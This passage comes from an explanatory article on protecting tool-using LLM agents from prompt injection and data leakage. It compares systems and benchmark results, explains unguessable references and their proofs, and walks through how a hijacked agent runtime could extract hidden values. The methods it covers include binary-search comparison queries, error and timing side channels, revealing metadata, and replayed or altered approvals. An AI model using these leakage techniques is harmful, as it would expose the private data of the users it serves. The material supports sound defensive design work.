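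Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda also combine the two kinds of control. Their boundary decides whether a call may proceed and removes protected records and fields before the result reaches the model. They ran 3,621 trials and counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action took effect. In their main comparison, the boundary reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2%, but task completion also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

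The failure rate combines disclosures with forbidden actions, so it doesn't show which part of the design was responsible for the result. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, recommends reporting the two kinds of failure separately. Ma and Schmid did so in two experiments.

### Faramesh compared with no defence

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a sink-side system that converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that different wordings of the same action produce the same digest. The system then permits the action, denies it or holds it until something changes, such as a person approving it. The tool acts only if it receives an approval bound to that digest. By design, Faramesh does not relay data or change what tools return, so it does not limit what the runtime reads.

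Ma and Schmid tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on two benchmarks, with Faramesh and with no defence. The first was Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has 2,000 attacks designed to make agents take harmful actions. The second was AgentLeak, from which they used the 496 scenarios that include an attacker.

| Measure | No defence | Faramesh |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on ASB | 91.65% | 0% |
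| AgentLeak: leak in any of the three channels below | 93.95% | 93.95% |
| Final answers | 33.47% | 33.47% |
| Messages between agents | 92.74% | 92.74% |
| Shared memory | 51.61% | 51.61% |

Faramesh stopped every harmful action on ASB and made no difference to leaks, as one would expect from a system that controls an agent's actions but not what it reads.

The comparison is not fully independent, however. Ma and Schmid, who were testing a competing design, ran Faramesh's original core but wrote the policies and the code connecting it to the benchmarks. In separate AgentLeak tests of tool arguments, Faramesh leaked in 100% of scenarios, as did the undefended agent. Tool arguments do pass through a sink-side check, so a stricter policy could have refused some of those calls. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of hijacked actions, Faramesh with these policies reduced successful attacks only from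 31.48% to 22.89%.

The exact match on AgentLeak is also suspicious. Models that run on a provider's servers can give slightly different answers each time, as Ma and Schmid acknowledge, so two independent runs would probably not agree to the hundredth of a percent on every channel. Both columns may come from the same model outputs. If so, the match illustrates how Faramesh works but adds little evidence beyond Fatmi's own description.

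Blocking an agent's bad actions does not necessarily get it back to its task. With Faramesh, no attacks on ASB succeeded, but the agent completed only 3.7% of its tasks, compared with 0.85% for the undefended agent, which the attacks usually diverted from its work. SecureClaw also had no successful attacks on ASB, but completed 88.9% of the tasks.

### Switching off one control at a time

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part does. Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw on the same small set of AgentLeak scenarios in four configurations, with 24 attacked scenarios and 24 ordinary ones in each:

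| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents (attacked) | Leaks in shared memory (attacked) | Leaks in ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both controls | 0/24 | 0/24 | 0/24 |
| References only | 0/24 | 0/24 | 0/24 |
| Action check only | 5/24 | 2/24 | 4/24 |
| Neither | 6/24 | 1/24 | 4/24 |

Removing the action check left leakage at zero. Removing the references caused leakage, and keeping the action check then made almost no difference to how much leaked. These results are better evidence than the Faramesh comparison because the rest of the system stays the same.

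The sample is small, though. A two-sided Fisher exact test comparing 5/24 with 0/24 gives a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20 if references had no effect. The difference in shared memory, 2/24 against 0/24, could easily be chance. Combining the two configurations without references gives 11 message leaks in 48 runs, against none in the 48 runs with references, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the configurations share scenarios, so the runs are not independent.

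Ma and Schmid also caution that the small set does not represent the whole benchmark. With neither control, a quarter of the attacked runs leaked in messages, compared with 92.74% for the undefended agent in the full test. The ablation is therefore useful for identifying which control stops internal leaks, but not for estimating how many it stops. The result is also consistent with how confinement works, since an agent that holds only a reference cannot pass on the value behind it.

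### Attacks on the commit path

Benchmarks of prompt injection test what a misled model happens to try. Theorem 1 covers a runtime that an attacker controls completely, so Ma and Schmid wrote 29 further cases aimed directly at the executor. In 25 of them the attacker misuses the approval process, for example by:

- altering a single bit of an approval, or leaving part of it out;
- changing the text, recipient or channel after approval;
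- using an approval from another user or session;
- submitting an approval that has expired, has a future date or has already served for another action;
- skipping the user's confirmation when the action requires it.

The executor denied all 25 attacks and accepted all four legitimate requests. The legitimate requests matter because an executor that refused everything would also block every attack.

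These results are good evidence that the checks work as intended, but weaker evidence that the system would withstand a determined attacker. Ma and Schmid aimed each attack at one or more of the checks they had built, while a real attacker would look for attacks they left out. The 25 cases are not a random sample of possible attacks, so the 25-out-of-25 result cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. None tests whether an attacker could reach the email service without going through the executor, although the theorem assumes this is impossible.

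Running more tests of the same kind does not fix this. Fatmi reports that 10,000 attempts to bypass Faramesh by calling a tool directly all failed. This shows that one defence works reliably, but every attempt used the same attack idea, which again came from the system's designer.

Tests that adapt to the system can find more. Millstone and colleagues included 20 tasks in which the attack changes in response to what the agent returns. They also looked for leaks that their boundary was not built to stop. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered its context and included it in its final answer. In another, the number of records left after filtering revealed hidden information. SecureClaw's code is public, so outside researchers can test its executor the same way.

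## Replacing sensitive values with references

A reference is an unguessable name that stands in for a sensitive value. The runtime can copy a reference and pass it on, but only trusted components can exchange it for the value. In Ma and Schmid's ablation, references were the mechanism that kept secrets out of messages and shared memory.

### The invoice's path through the system

In the design by Ma and Schmid, reading the invoice and sending it to the approver takes five steps:

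1. The runtime asks a tool for the invoice. The tool's answer goes to the gateway.
2. The gateway puts the full invoice in the trusted data store, with a record of who may use it and where it may go.
3. The gateway returns a reference, which Ma and Schmid write as INV_42 for readability. In the version they tested, a short summary comes with it so that the runtime can plan.
4. The runtime carries INV_42 through its work. It may save the reference in memory, mention it to another agent or put it in a tool call.
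5. The runtime proposes emailing INV_42 to the approver. If the request passes the PREVIEW-COMMIT checks and the restrictions on the reference allow it, the executor fetches the invoice from the data store and attaches it to the email.

Only the last step resolves the reference, replacing the name with the stored value. The invoice then goes to the email service and does not return to the runtime.

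The agent now leaves a meaningless string, plus whatever information was included in the summary, where an unprotected agent would leave copies of the invoice. This also makes cleanup after a hijacking easier. Nobody has to search for paraphrases of the string, and if a trusted component deletes the stored invoice, every copy of the reference becomes useless, including copies in other companies' systems.

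*AOHP* (2026), an agent harness built into an operating system, extends the idea to what an agent sees on a screen by replacing sensitive content on application pages with placeholders. When the agent has to enter a card number in a form, a trusted executor fills in the field directly. When the number is needed in a command or a request to another program, the executor inserts it as the request leaves the system.

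Many ordinary agents also use pointers to data, but they do so to save space in the context window. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes how harnesses now often save a long tool result to a file and give the model a pointer or a short preview. The agent can open that file at any time, so the pointer does not confine the data. A reference protects the invoice only because the runtime cannot follow it.

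### How the gateway makes a reference

Ma and Schmid give this construction:

reference = HMAC-SHA256(k, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

The symbol ‖ means joining the inputs end to end. HMAC-SHA256 is the same keyed digest that PREVIEW-COMMIT uses to tie an approval to a request, but here it produces a name. Each input has a purpose:

- The nonce is a value that the gateway uses only once. It gives every read a new reference, even when the agent reads the same invoice twice. Comparing two references therefore doesn't reveal whether they stand for the same document.
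- The session identifies the current interaction, so references from different sessions differ even if a faulty generator repeats a nonce.
- The object identifies the stored item, for instance by a record number. It does not include the invoice's contents.
- The key k is a secret that only trusted components hold. Session and record numbers can be predictable, and a nonce has to be unique but not necessarily secret. Without the key, an attacker who knew all three could calculate the reference.

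The output is 256 bits long and looks random. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the invoice, so the executor retrieves it by looking up the reference in the data store.

Someone who steals a reference and the key k still has to get the invoice out of the data store, because the reference does not contain the invoice, even in encrypted form. With an encrypted copy, anyone who saved it could read the invoice if they later obtained the key.

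The gateway could also draw a long random number for each read instead of calculating the reference. Ma and Schmid's security proof allows either method. Since the data store has to look up the reference in both cases, the random number is simpler, but its safety depends entirely on the quality of the random number generator.

Data protection law has a similar technique called pseudonymisation. EDPB (2025), a summary of guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, describes it as replacing personal data with information that doesn't directly identify anyone. Linking the data back to a person then requires additional information, such as a lookup table or a secret key. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* reports that the guidelines distinguish pseudonyms that always stay the same for one person from pseudonyms that change with each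 interaction. References with a fresh nonce are of the second kind. The guidelines also note that using lookup tables means storing a potentially large set of personal data securely. An agent's data store has the same drawback, because it holds in one place the values an attacker would most want.

### Why a hash of the value would not be safe

Hashing would be a simpler way to name a value. A hash function turns any input into a short string, always gives the same string for the same input, and can't practically be reversed. The hash of a bank account number looks like random characters, but that doesn't make it a safe stand-in for the number.

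In a 2012 blog post for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Ed Felten, then its chief technologist, explained the flaw. There are only a billion possible US Social Security numbers, so an attacker can hash every one and see which result matches, without reversing the function. Felten estimated that a laptop could do this in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and FTC staff said that by 2024 it took seconds.

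Many values in an invoice are even easier to guess. An amount below $10,000 has only a million possibilities, counting every cent, and the vendor is probably on a list that the attacker can obtain. A hijacked agent can often run code in a sandbox, so it could test all these guesses there without sending any suspicious requests, and trusted components would not detect it.

The FTC brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, over sharing health data with Facebook. BetterHelp had sent hashed email addresses instead of readable ones. The complaint alleges that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

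A common suggestion is to add a salt, a random string hashed along with the value. When a reader proposed this under Felten's post, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky replied that systems normally store the salt in the open beside the hash. A public salt stops an attacker from preparing a table of hashes in advance, but trying a billion numbers against one salted hash is still quick. Felten agreed that the extra input must be well chosen and kept secret.

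A keyed hash of the value, such as HMAC-SHA256(k, account number), meets that requirement. The runtime can't test guesses on its own because it doesn't have the key. But equal values still produce equal strings, which is a serious weakness in an agent that reads documents from strangers. An attacker who suspects that a competitor uses a certain bank account could send an invoice containing that number. If the gateway gave both numbers the same string, a hijacked runtime could detect the match and confirm the attacker's guess without the key.

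Ma and Schmid avoid this problem by calculating references from the key, the nonce and two identifiers, without the sensitive value. An attacker who guesses the account number correctly therefore can't use the reference to confirm the guess.

### Restrictions on each reference

The data store keeps five restrictions with each reference, and the executor enforces them before it resolves anything.

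| Restriction | Misuse it blocks in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Caller | Another employee's agent gets hold of the reference and tries to use it |
| Session | An agent hijacked next week finds the reference in an old log and asks to send the invoice |
| Expiry time | The runtime tries to use the reference long after the task, in a session that is still open |
| Object version | The invoice changes after the approval, and the runtime tries to send the new one |
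| Permitted destinations | The runtime asks to send the invoice to an outside address |

These checks distinguish a reference from the signed web links that cloud companies offer. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012) describes how Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure support links that contain a query, an expiry time and a signature. Such a link limits how long somebody can fetch a file, but a runtime that received one could use it to read the file.

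The session restriction is safer, but it makes references unsuitable as permanent notes. If an agent saves a reference in long-term memory and returns to the task the next day in a new session, the reference no longer works. The agent has to request the invoice again, and the gateway checks again whether the employee may have it.

A similar problem arises when work passes from one user's agent to another's. *Capacity* (2023), a system for protecting data inside ordinary programs, signs each reference with a secret key and a session-specific value, and checks the signature before each use. When one part of a program hands a reference to another, a trusted component verifies that the sender owns it, then signs it again for the recipient. A gateway could do the same when an employee's agent hands the invoice to the approver's agent.

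### Where the idea comes from

References of this kind come from capability systems, in which a program can act only on things for which it holds an unforgeable token. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the word "capability" for such a token in the 1960s.

By contrast, an ordinary program such as a web browser normally runs with all the powers of its user, even while it processes a page from a stranger. Security researchers call this ambient authority. An unprotected email agent has it too, because it can open any message in the mailbox while it follows instructions from only one of them.

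*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to UNIX, a widely used family of operating systems. A UNIX program refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights the program has over the file. The program can make further capabilities from this one, but only with the same rights or fewer. Once a program enters "capability mode", it cannot leave, and it can no longer open a file just by naming it.

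Watson and colleagues put the check on these rights in a single function of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every use of a descriptor passes through that function, a property called complete mediation. They also changed the function so that all code calling it had to specify which rights it needed. This let the compiler find any calls they had missed, which helped prove that mediation was complete. Complete mediation is harder for an agent's gateway because the data it must intercept comes from many separate services.

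A Capsicum capability with read permission lets its holder read the file, but a reference must keep its holder from reading the sensitive value. References are more like the sealed capabilities in CHERI, a set of security features for processors. *CAPIO* (2025) explains that a program can't use or alter a sealed capability until software with the matching authority unseals it. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes how one component can therefore give another a sealed pointer that the recipient can't inspect or tamper with. The runtime is like that recipient, and the executor is like the software with the authority to unseal.

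In CHERI the processor prevents forgery, and in Capsicum the kernel does. A reference has no such protection because it is text, and a language model can write any text, so the reference has to be too hard to guess. Cryptographic capabilities, which David Chaum proposed and the Amoeba operating system later used, took this approach decades ago. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* criticizes them because nothing confined them once a program had them. That weakness would be serious in an agent, because a hijacked runtime can copy a string into any message it writes. SecureClaw checks the caller and session, so a copied reference doesn't work for whoever receives it.

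### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Ma and Schmid's Theorem 2 covers the strictest version of the design, in which the runtime gets references and non-sensitive metadata but no summaries. The proof uses a game in which a referee takes two possible secrets, such as invoices for $4,200 and $9,800, and stores one behind a reference. The attacker fully controls the runtime and may request protected reads, pass references between agents and submit made-up references in the hope that one is real. It wins if it can tell which secret the referee stored.

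The theorem limits the attacker's advantage, meaning how much the runtime's access helps beyond the metadata that the design openly discloses:

advantage ≤ min(1, q × N / 2^κ) + ε

Here q is the number of guesses, N is the number of live references (those that currently work), and κ is the length of a reference in bits. The last term, ε, accounts for the chance that an attacker could tell HMAC-SHA256 output from random bits. Cryptographers consider that chance negligible, and it is zero if the gateway draws references at random.

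The proof replaces every reference with a random string unrelated to any invoice. The runtime would see no difference, except with the small probability that ε allows, so it can't learn anything about the invoice from the reference itself. The exception is if the runtime guesses a live reference that the gateway had not given it and gets a trusted component to resolve it. At most N of the 2^κ possible references are live, so one guess succeeds with probability at most N/2^κ, and q guesses with probability at most qN/2^κ.

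Suppose the attacker makes a million guesses while a thousand references are live. The result depends heavily on the length of the references:

| Random bits in a reference | Upper limit on the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | about 5 in 10¹¹ |
| 128 | about 3 in 10³⁰ |

With 128 random bits per reference, the chance that a million guesses hit one of a thousand live references is 10⁶ × 10³ / 2¹²⁸ = 10⁹ / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need about 10²² years on average to find one. Every guess also has to go to a trusted component, which can count failures and cut off the session, whereas an attacker testing guesses against a plain hash has no such limit.

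The bound is conservative in one respect, because it counts any guess that matches a valid reference as a successful attack. In practice, the guessed reference would usually belong to another caller or session, and the executor would refuse to resolve it.

Website developers use nearly the same calculation for session IDs, the strings that identify logged-in visitors. In *Insufficient Session ID Length*, Karnes recommends at least 64 bits of randomness and warns against judging an ID by its length. A 16-character ID that always starts with "DECAFBAD" and ends with eight random hexadecimal digits has only 32 random bits. With 10,000 valid IDs, an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would find one in about seven minutes on average.

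The same warning applies to references, because if a system used names like INV_42, an attacker could try INV_43. Ma and Schmid use that name only as an illustration, but they also mention short reference IDs such as EMAIL_REF_3 in their benchmark tests. The theorem requires at least 128 unpredictable bits, so its guessing bound doesn't cover such names. Their safety depends on the authorization checks that apply when a trusted component resolves them.

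### What the secrecy depends on

Guessing a reference with 128 random bits is so unlikely to work that an attacker would look for another way in. Theorem 2 depends on several assumptions about the system around the references, and the low odds of guessing don't show that those assumptions hold.

Every sensitive read has to go through the gateway. If the invoice is also in a shared folder the sandbox can open, the runtime can read it without resolving any reference. The gateway also has to recognize every protected field, because any field it misses reaches the runtime as plaintext. The theorem is still correct in both cases, but it does not apply to the exposed data.

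The trusted components, including the data store, must also stay secure. Even an attacker who could alter the store's records but not read the invoices might link a reference to a different document.

The theorem also requires that a failed attempt to resolve a reference reveals only a generic refusal. If the system returned different errors for references that had expired and references that had never existed, a runtime that could guess or obtain other people's references could find out which documents they had recently been using.

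Errors that depend on the hidden value are worse. A payment tool might let the runtime set a maximum amount and reject the payment if the hidden invoice exceeds it. The runtime could start with a maximum of $5,000, then try $2,500 or $7,500 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Twenty results distinguish 2²⁰, or just over a million, possibilities, which is enough to find an amount below $10,000 to the exact cent. If the tool checks the limit at the preview stage, the attacker could do this without making any real payments.

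In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe this type of leak in another design for protecting agents. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit each time. A program that repeats an action as many times as a secret number reveals that number to anyone who can count the repetitions, and an operation that takes longer for some values leaks information through its timing. Tallam and Miller suggest returning success and failure in the same format, combining repeated actions into one request, and making every operation take as long as the slowest case. Uniform timing would slow many quick requests.

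When SecureClaw's executor refuses an action, it replies with one of a fixed set of templates. The reply contains a broad category of action, a reason code and a suggestion for a safe next step, but nothing that the executor obtained by resolving a reference. This keeps invoice text out of the reply, but the choice of template can still depend on the invoice. If the policy engine denies payments above $5,000, a denial reveals that the hidden amount is above $5,000.

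Theorem 2 permits that leak because it only guarantees that the runtime learns nothing beyond the metadata it may see, and Ma and Schmid include policy decisions and refusal templates in that metadata. A designer who wants to keep the amount secret therefore has to check the rules as well as the references. One option is to have a person review payments near the limit, so that the runtime gets the same reply either way. The delay could still reveal something if only some payments need a review.

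### What a reference still discloses

The metadata can be sensitive even when no rule depends on the hidden value. Ma and Schmid's list of what the runtime may see includes the references themselves, the type of each hidden value, expiry times, policy decisions and refusal templates.

The type is often the most informative part of a reference. *AOHP* labels its placeholders with a type, such as "payment-card" or "home-address", followed by a random identifier. The label "payment-card" reveals little, since nearly every shopper has a card. In a patient's file, a reference labelled "HIV medication" would disclose the diagnosis even with the text hidden. A broader label such as "medical record" would be safer.

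The number of references can also reveal sensitive information. If a search for a vendor's correspondence returns one invoice and nine references labelled "payment reminder", the results reveal to the runtime that the company pays late. Similarly, if the gateway returns a criminal record reference only for people who have a record and leaves the field blank for everyone else, the reference reveals that the record exists even though its text is hidden. The gateway can avoid this by returning a reference for everyone, although the executor must then handle references to empty values.

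Timing can also reveal information. The runtime can observe when it receives a reference, and a new one that appears the night before a board meeting may be revealing. If the gateway takes longer to store a large file than a small one, the delay reveals something about the file's size. Processing time isn't on Ma and Schmid's list of permitted metadata, so the proof assumes that it reveals nothing. A real gateway would need to delay its fastest replies to make that assumption true.

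These clues can also leave the runtime. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) points out that an agent's legitimate actions on the web can reveal private context even if the agent never sends the data. For example, if an agent receives a reference labelled "oncology report" and then searches for cancer specialists, its query reveals to the search engine that the user may have cancer.

The fresh nonce prevents the runtime from using references to determine whether two reads returned the same document. Hiding the remaining metadata makes the agent less useful. A gateway could give every value the same label and return a fixed number of references for each search, adding dummy ones where necessary. The metadata would then reveal almost nothing to the runtime, but the agent couldn't fill in an order form because it couldn't distinguish a payment card from a home address.

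## Letting the runtime work with values it cannot see

Suppose the employee asks the agent to send a reminder about every overdue invoice, and the agent holds ten references. The agent can move documents using only their references, but it can't tell from them which invoices are overdue.

In *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much hiding too much data can reduce task completion. Their agent answered questions about hospital records by writing database queries, with earlier queries as examples. A trusted local program hid the patient identifiers in those examples. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 52.3% of its tasks when the program replaced whole fields with references, and 84.2% when it replaced only the sensitive parts of each field. With MiniMax-M2.5, the rates were 6.2% and 76.8%.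 Protected values reached the model's provider in at most 1% of trials with either method.

The hidden fields also contained operators and other parts of the query, which the model needed as a pattern. It didn't need the patient numbers, as long as a trusted component put them back before the query ran. Without that step, the success rate with DeepSeek fell to 4.8%.

An overdue invoice is harder to handle because the agent needs the due date, which is also the protected value. A designer can either let a trusted component work on the hidden date or deliberately reveal some information about it to the runtime.

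### Computing on hidden values in FlowFence

*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) presents a system for smart homes in which apps compute on data they can't see. In the paper's main example, an app unlocks the front door when a camera recognizes a face. The app also reports over the internet whether the door is open. The owner wants both functions but doesn't want the app to send out pictures. Ordinary permissions can't prevent this, because an app that may use both the camera and the internet can send what the camera sees over the internet.

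FlowFence splits the app in two. The code that handles sensitive data goes into "Quarantined Modules", which are functions that run in sandboxes. The remaining code decides which module to run, but it holds only references, which the paper calls opaque handles. Unlocking the door works like this:

1. A module takes a picture. FlowFence stores it with the label "camera" and returns a handle.
2. The door app passes this handle to its recognition module, along with a handle for the door's current state.
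3. FlowFence starts a clean sandbox, replaces the handles with the real data and gives the sandbox both labels.
4. The module checks the face. If the person is authorized and the door is locked, it asks a trusted interface to open the door.
5. The trusted interface checks that data with these labels may reach the lock, then opens it.

If another module tries to send the picture to the internet, the trusted interface blocks it, because no rule allows camera data to go there. The code inside the modules can be untrusted because FlowFence tracks what enters each sandbox and controls what leaves. Darkly, an earlier system, also used opaque handles, but let only trusted functions work on the data behind them.

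Everything a module returns becomes another handle. Outside the sandbox, this handle hides the result's value, type, size and labels, and even whether the module failed. The rest of the app therefore can't act differently depending on whether the face matched. That would create an implicit flow, in which information leaks through the program's behavior.

An invoice agent could use the same design. A module would read the due date, compare it with today's date and send the reminder itself. The agent would run the module on all ten references without learning which vendors had received a reminder. This works for jobs that someone can program in advance. But agents normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, which this design would hide from them.

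The added computing time and programming effort were modest. Three apps that Fernandes and colleagues converted grew from 232 to 332 lines of code on average. Recognizing a face and unlocking the door took 882 milliseconds instead of 841.

Some information can still get out. A malicious module could encode a secret in how long it takes to finish. Fernandes and colleagues exclude such timing signals from their threat model, but suggest returning the handle immediately and running the module later. The rules in the door example also permit a leak. The app is allowed to report the door's state to a website, and it opens the door only for an authorized face. Even though no picture leaves the house, whoever runs the website can infer from an open door that the camera has probably just recognized somebody.

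### Ready-made operations in AOHP

In *AOHP*, the agent sends a placeholder and a request, rather than code, to a trusted vault that can format, compare, validate or combine hidden values. For example, the vault could combine a hidden name and address into a delivery label. Before acting, it checks its policy and asks the user for approval when necessary. If the result is still sensitive, the vault returns another placeholder. The new value carries a record of where its data came from, so the system can apply restrictions on the address to the label as well.

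A delivery label is as sensitive as the address on it, but it is less clear whether the answer to "is this invoice overdue?" needs the same protection. If the vault returns a placeholder, the agent still doesn't know whether to send a reminder, while a plain-text "yes" lets it decide but reveals something about the due date to the runtime. The paper gives no rule for deciding which results are still sensitive.

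The security evaluation used a payment app built for the purpose. The system passed all five checks, including that card numbers appeared as references and that payments required the user's consent. None of the checks tested a runtime that makes many queries about the same hidden value.

### How repeated comparisons reveal a value

Suppose the vault will say whether a hidden amount is at least some number that the runtime chooses. The amount is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, so there are 1,024 possibilities. A hijacked runtime can halve the range with each question, as it could with the payment tool's error messages described earlier. If the amount is $700, the search goes as follows:

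| Is the amount at least… | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| $512? | Yes | $512–1,023 |
| $768? | No | $512–767 |
| $640? | Yes | $640–767 |
| $704? | No | $640–703 |
| $672? | Yes | $672–703 |
| $688? | Yes | $688–703 |
| $696? | Yes | $696–703 |
| $700? | Yes | $700–703 |
| $702? | No | $700–701 |
| $701? | No | $700 |

Ten yes-or-no answers are enough because they can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. For N possible values, the runtime needs at most log₂ N questions, rounded up, so it can find a due date within a given year in nine. A designer could fix the payment tool's errors, but answering these questions is the vault's intended function.

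One defence is to stop the runtime from choosing the number used in the comparison. For a due date, the vault could allow comparison only with today's date, taken from a trusted clock. An agent that checked every morning would still learn the due date when the answer changed from "no" to "yes", but by then it would need to know that the invoice was overdue anyway.

This defence is weaker if the vault also compares two hidden values with each other. An attacker could send the company an invoice for $512 and have the hijacked runtime ask the vault which of two references stands for the larger amount. The runtime would never supply a number, but the attacker would know one of the two amounts and could narrow down the other by sending more invoices.

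Allowing only equality questions slows the search, since a wrong guess rules out just one candidate. That protects a long random key, but 19 questions are always enough to identify a vendor known to be one of 20.

The vault could also limit the number of answers. After three of the comparisons above, 128 amounts would still be possible. The vault would have to count answers for each stored invoice, because SecureClaw creates a new reference each time the agent reads the same invoice, and a count attached to the reference would restart at zero.

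In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a cumulative limit on what messages between agents could reveal. Their system estimates how much each message adds to what an attacker could infer from the earlier ones, and withholds any message that would take the total over a budget. They measured leakage by how much more often the best of five attackers identified the protected fact from internal traffic than from the public result alone. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased task success from 42.1% to 56.7% and leakage from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Doubling the budget from there increased leakage but not task success. The tests used only three small open-weight models. The method also depends on how accurately the system estimates risk, whereas a vault that answers yes-or-no questions can count its answers exactly.

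The choice of operations affects how quickly an agent uses up such a budget. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for an untrusted model that plans work on private files. If each operation does a large part of the job, the trusted side does most of the reasoning and the model contributes little. With smaller operations the model can contribute more, but it needs many calls, and each one may reveal something. *PlanTwin* has the model decide the order of the work and trusted software inspect the contents.

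### Planning summaries

Telling the runtime that an invoice is overdue deliberately releases information, which is called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a standard scheme that classifies release policies by what they release, who may release it, where and when. For the invoice, a policy might allow the vault to release only a "yes" or "no" to the agent handling reminders, once a day until the company pays.

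SecureClaw's planning summaries release much more at once, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday." The agent can now work out for itself whether the invoice is overdue, and can also answer questions that the designer didn't foresee. The gateway follows fixed rules:

- It keeps up to eight fields or items from each container, such as a record or a list.
- It cuts each text field off at 512 characters.
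- It replaces identifiers, such as email addresses, account numbers and web addresses, with tokens that it assigns afresh for each read.
- It removes certain markers and tags that it treats as suspicious.

These limits apply to each field and container, so they don't cap the whole summary. A record with eight text fields, each at its limit, can yield 4,096 characters, and one with eight sections of eight such fields can yield 32,768.

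*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead leaves the decision to a separate language model. This model receives the protected records and a proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. It may catch a paraphrase that a fixed rule would miss, but it can make mistakes. SecureClaw's rules give the same result every time, but they check length and pattern, so they treat a diagnosis and a delivery note alike.

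### Measuring what a summary reveals

Ma and Schmid measure the effect of a summary by asking how well it distinguishes two possible secrets. They use total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

Δ(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

P(s) is the probability that the first secret produces summary s, Q(s) is the probability that the second secret does, and the sum covers all possible summaries. The distance is 0 if the summaries don't help tell the secrets apart, and 1 if they always identify which secret produced them.

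Suppose a gateway summarized invoices as "large" or "small", using "large" 70% of the time for one invoice and 40% for another. The distance Δ would be ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. An attacker who initially considers the two invoices equally likely and sees one summary can guess which invoice it describes with probability at most (1 + Δ)/2, or 65%.

Theorem 3 uses this distance to extend Theorem 2, which covers references without summaries. In the new game, the runtime makes m authorized reads. For each read there are two possible secrets, and a referee decides at the start whether to use the first or the second secret of every pair. The attacker sees the references and summaries and tries to work out which the referee chose. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "second" in the two cases. The theorem gives the limit

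advantage ≤ min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) + 2 × (min(1, q × N / 2^κ) + ε)

Δ₁ is the distance between the two possible summaries at the first read, Δ₂ is the distance at the second, and so on. The second part is twice Theorem 2's small allowance for guessing references, because that allowance applies once to each of the two cases. With 128-bit references, the second part is negligible, so the result depends on the summaries.

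The proof starts with the summaries of the first set of secrets and replaces them one at a time with summaries of the second set. Each replacement increases the attacker's advantage by at most the distance for that read, so the total advantage is at most the sum of the distances. For ten reads at a distance of 0.05 each, that limit is 0.5.

The addition is valid only if no hidden information carries over between reads. If the gateway kept its tokens between reads, an address that appeared in two documents would get the same token in both, revealing to the runtime that the documents were connected. Ma and Schmid therefore had the gateway reset its tokens for each read.

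### The test on 122 pairs

To test SecureClaw's rules, Ma and Schmid prepared 122 pairs of inputs resembling tool outputs. The inputs in each pair differed in one sensitive place. Because the rules are deterministic, a pair's two summaries are either identical (distance 0) or different (distance 1).

| What differed between the two inputs | Pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, account numbers, web addresses and other recognized identifiers | 55 | 0 |
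| Text beyond 512 characters, or items and fields beyond the eighth | 22 | 0 |
| Suspicious markers and tagged text that the gateway removes | 10 | 0 |
| Free text within the first 512 characters | 12 | 1 |
| Items among the first eight in a list | 8 | 1 |
| Subject lines | 6 | 1 |
| Names in plain text in a transaction record | 6 | 1 |
| Malformed identifiers | 3 | 1 |

The rules work well for identifiers they recognize. If two invoices differ only in the bank account number, both summaries contain the same token in its place. A badly malformed account number can get through because it doesn't fit the pattern. A person's name also gets through, even though the gateway hides that person's email address.

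The zeros for long documents depend on where the secret is. The runtime can read only the first 512 characters of an email, so it would see a sentence about a planned merger if the sender put it in the opening paragraph, but not if it came after that limit.

### Why the average is not a guarantee

The distance was 1 in 35 of the 122 pairs and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.287. This average depends on the mix of examples. With twelve more pairs that differed in short free text, it would have been 47/134, or 0.351, with no change to the system. If the test had used only recognized identifiers, it would have been 0. The average therefore doesn't show that a summary reveals about 29% of a secret, or that an attacker's advantage is at most 0.287. Ma and Schmid warn that the figure is a diagnostic for their test set and not a worst-case bound.

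The distance in Theorem 3 must be the one for the secrets at stake. If a single read has a distance of 1, the first part of the limit is already 1. No advantage can exceed 1, so the theorem then rules nothing out, and the same limit would hold for a system that gave the runtime the whole document.

The distance can be 1 even when the runtime learns only part of the information. If a summary revealed only whether an invoice exceeded $5,000, the distance between invoices for $4,200 and $9,800 would be 1, but the runtime would learn a single bit. SecureClaw is less restrictive with short text. It copies the first 512 characters unchanged, except for identifiers and suspicious markers.

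A secret in a short text field can therefore reach the runtime even when every component works as designed. For example, a doctor's note may begin with the diagnosis, or an email may have the subject "Offer to buy our largest competitor". A hijacked agent can then pass the secret on.

### Ma and Schmid's reply

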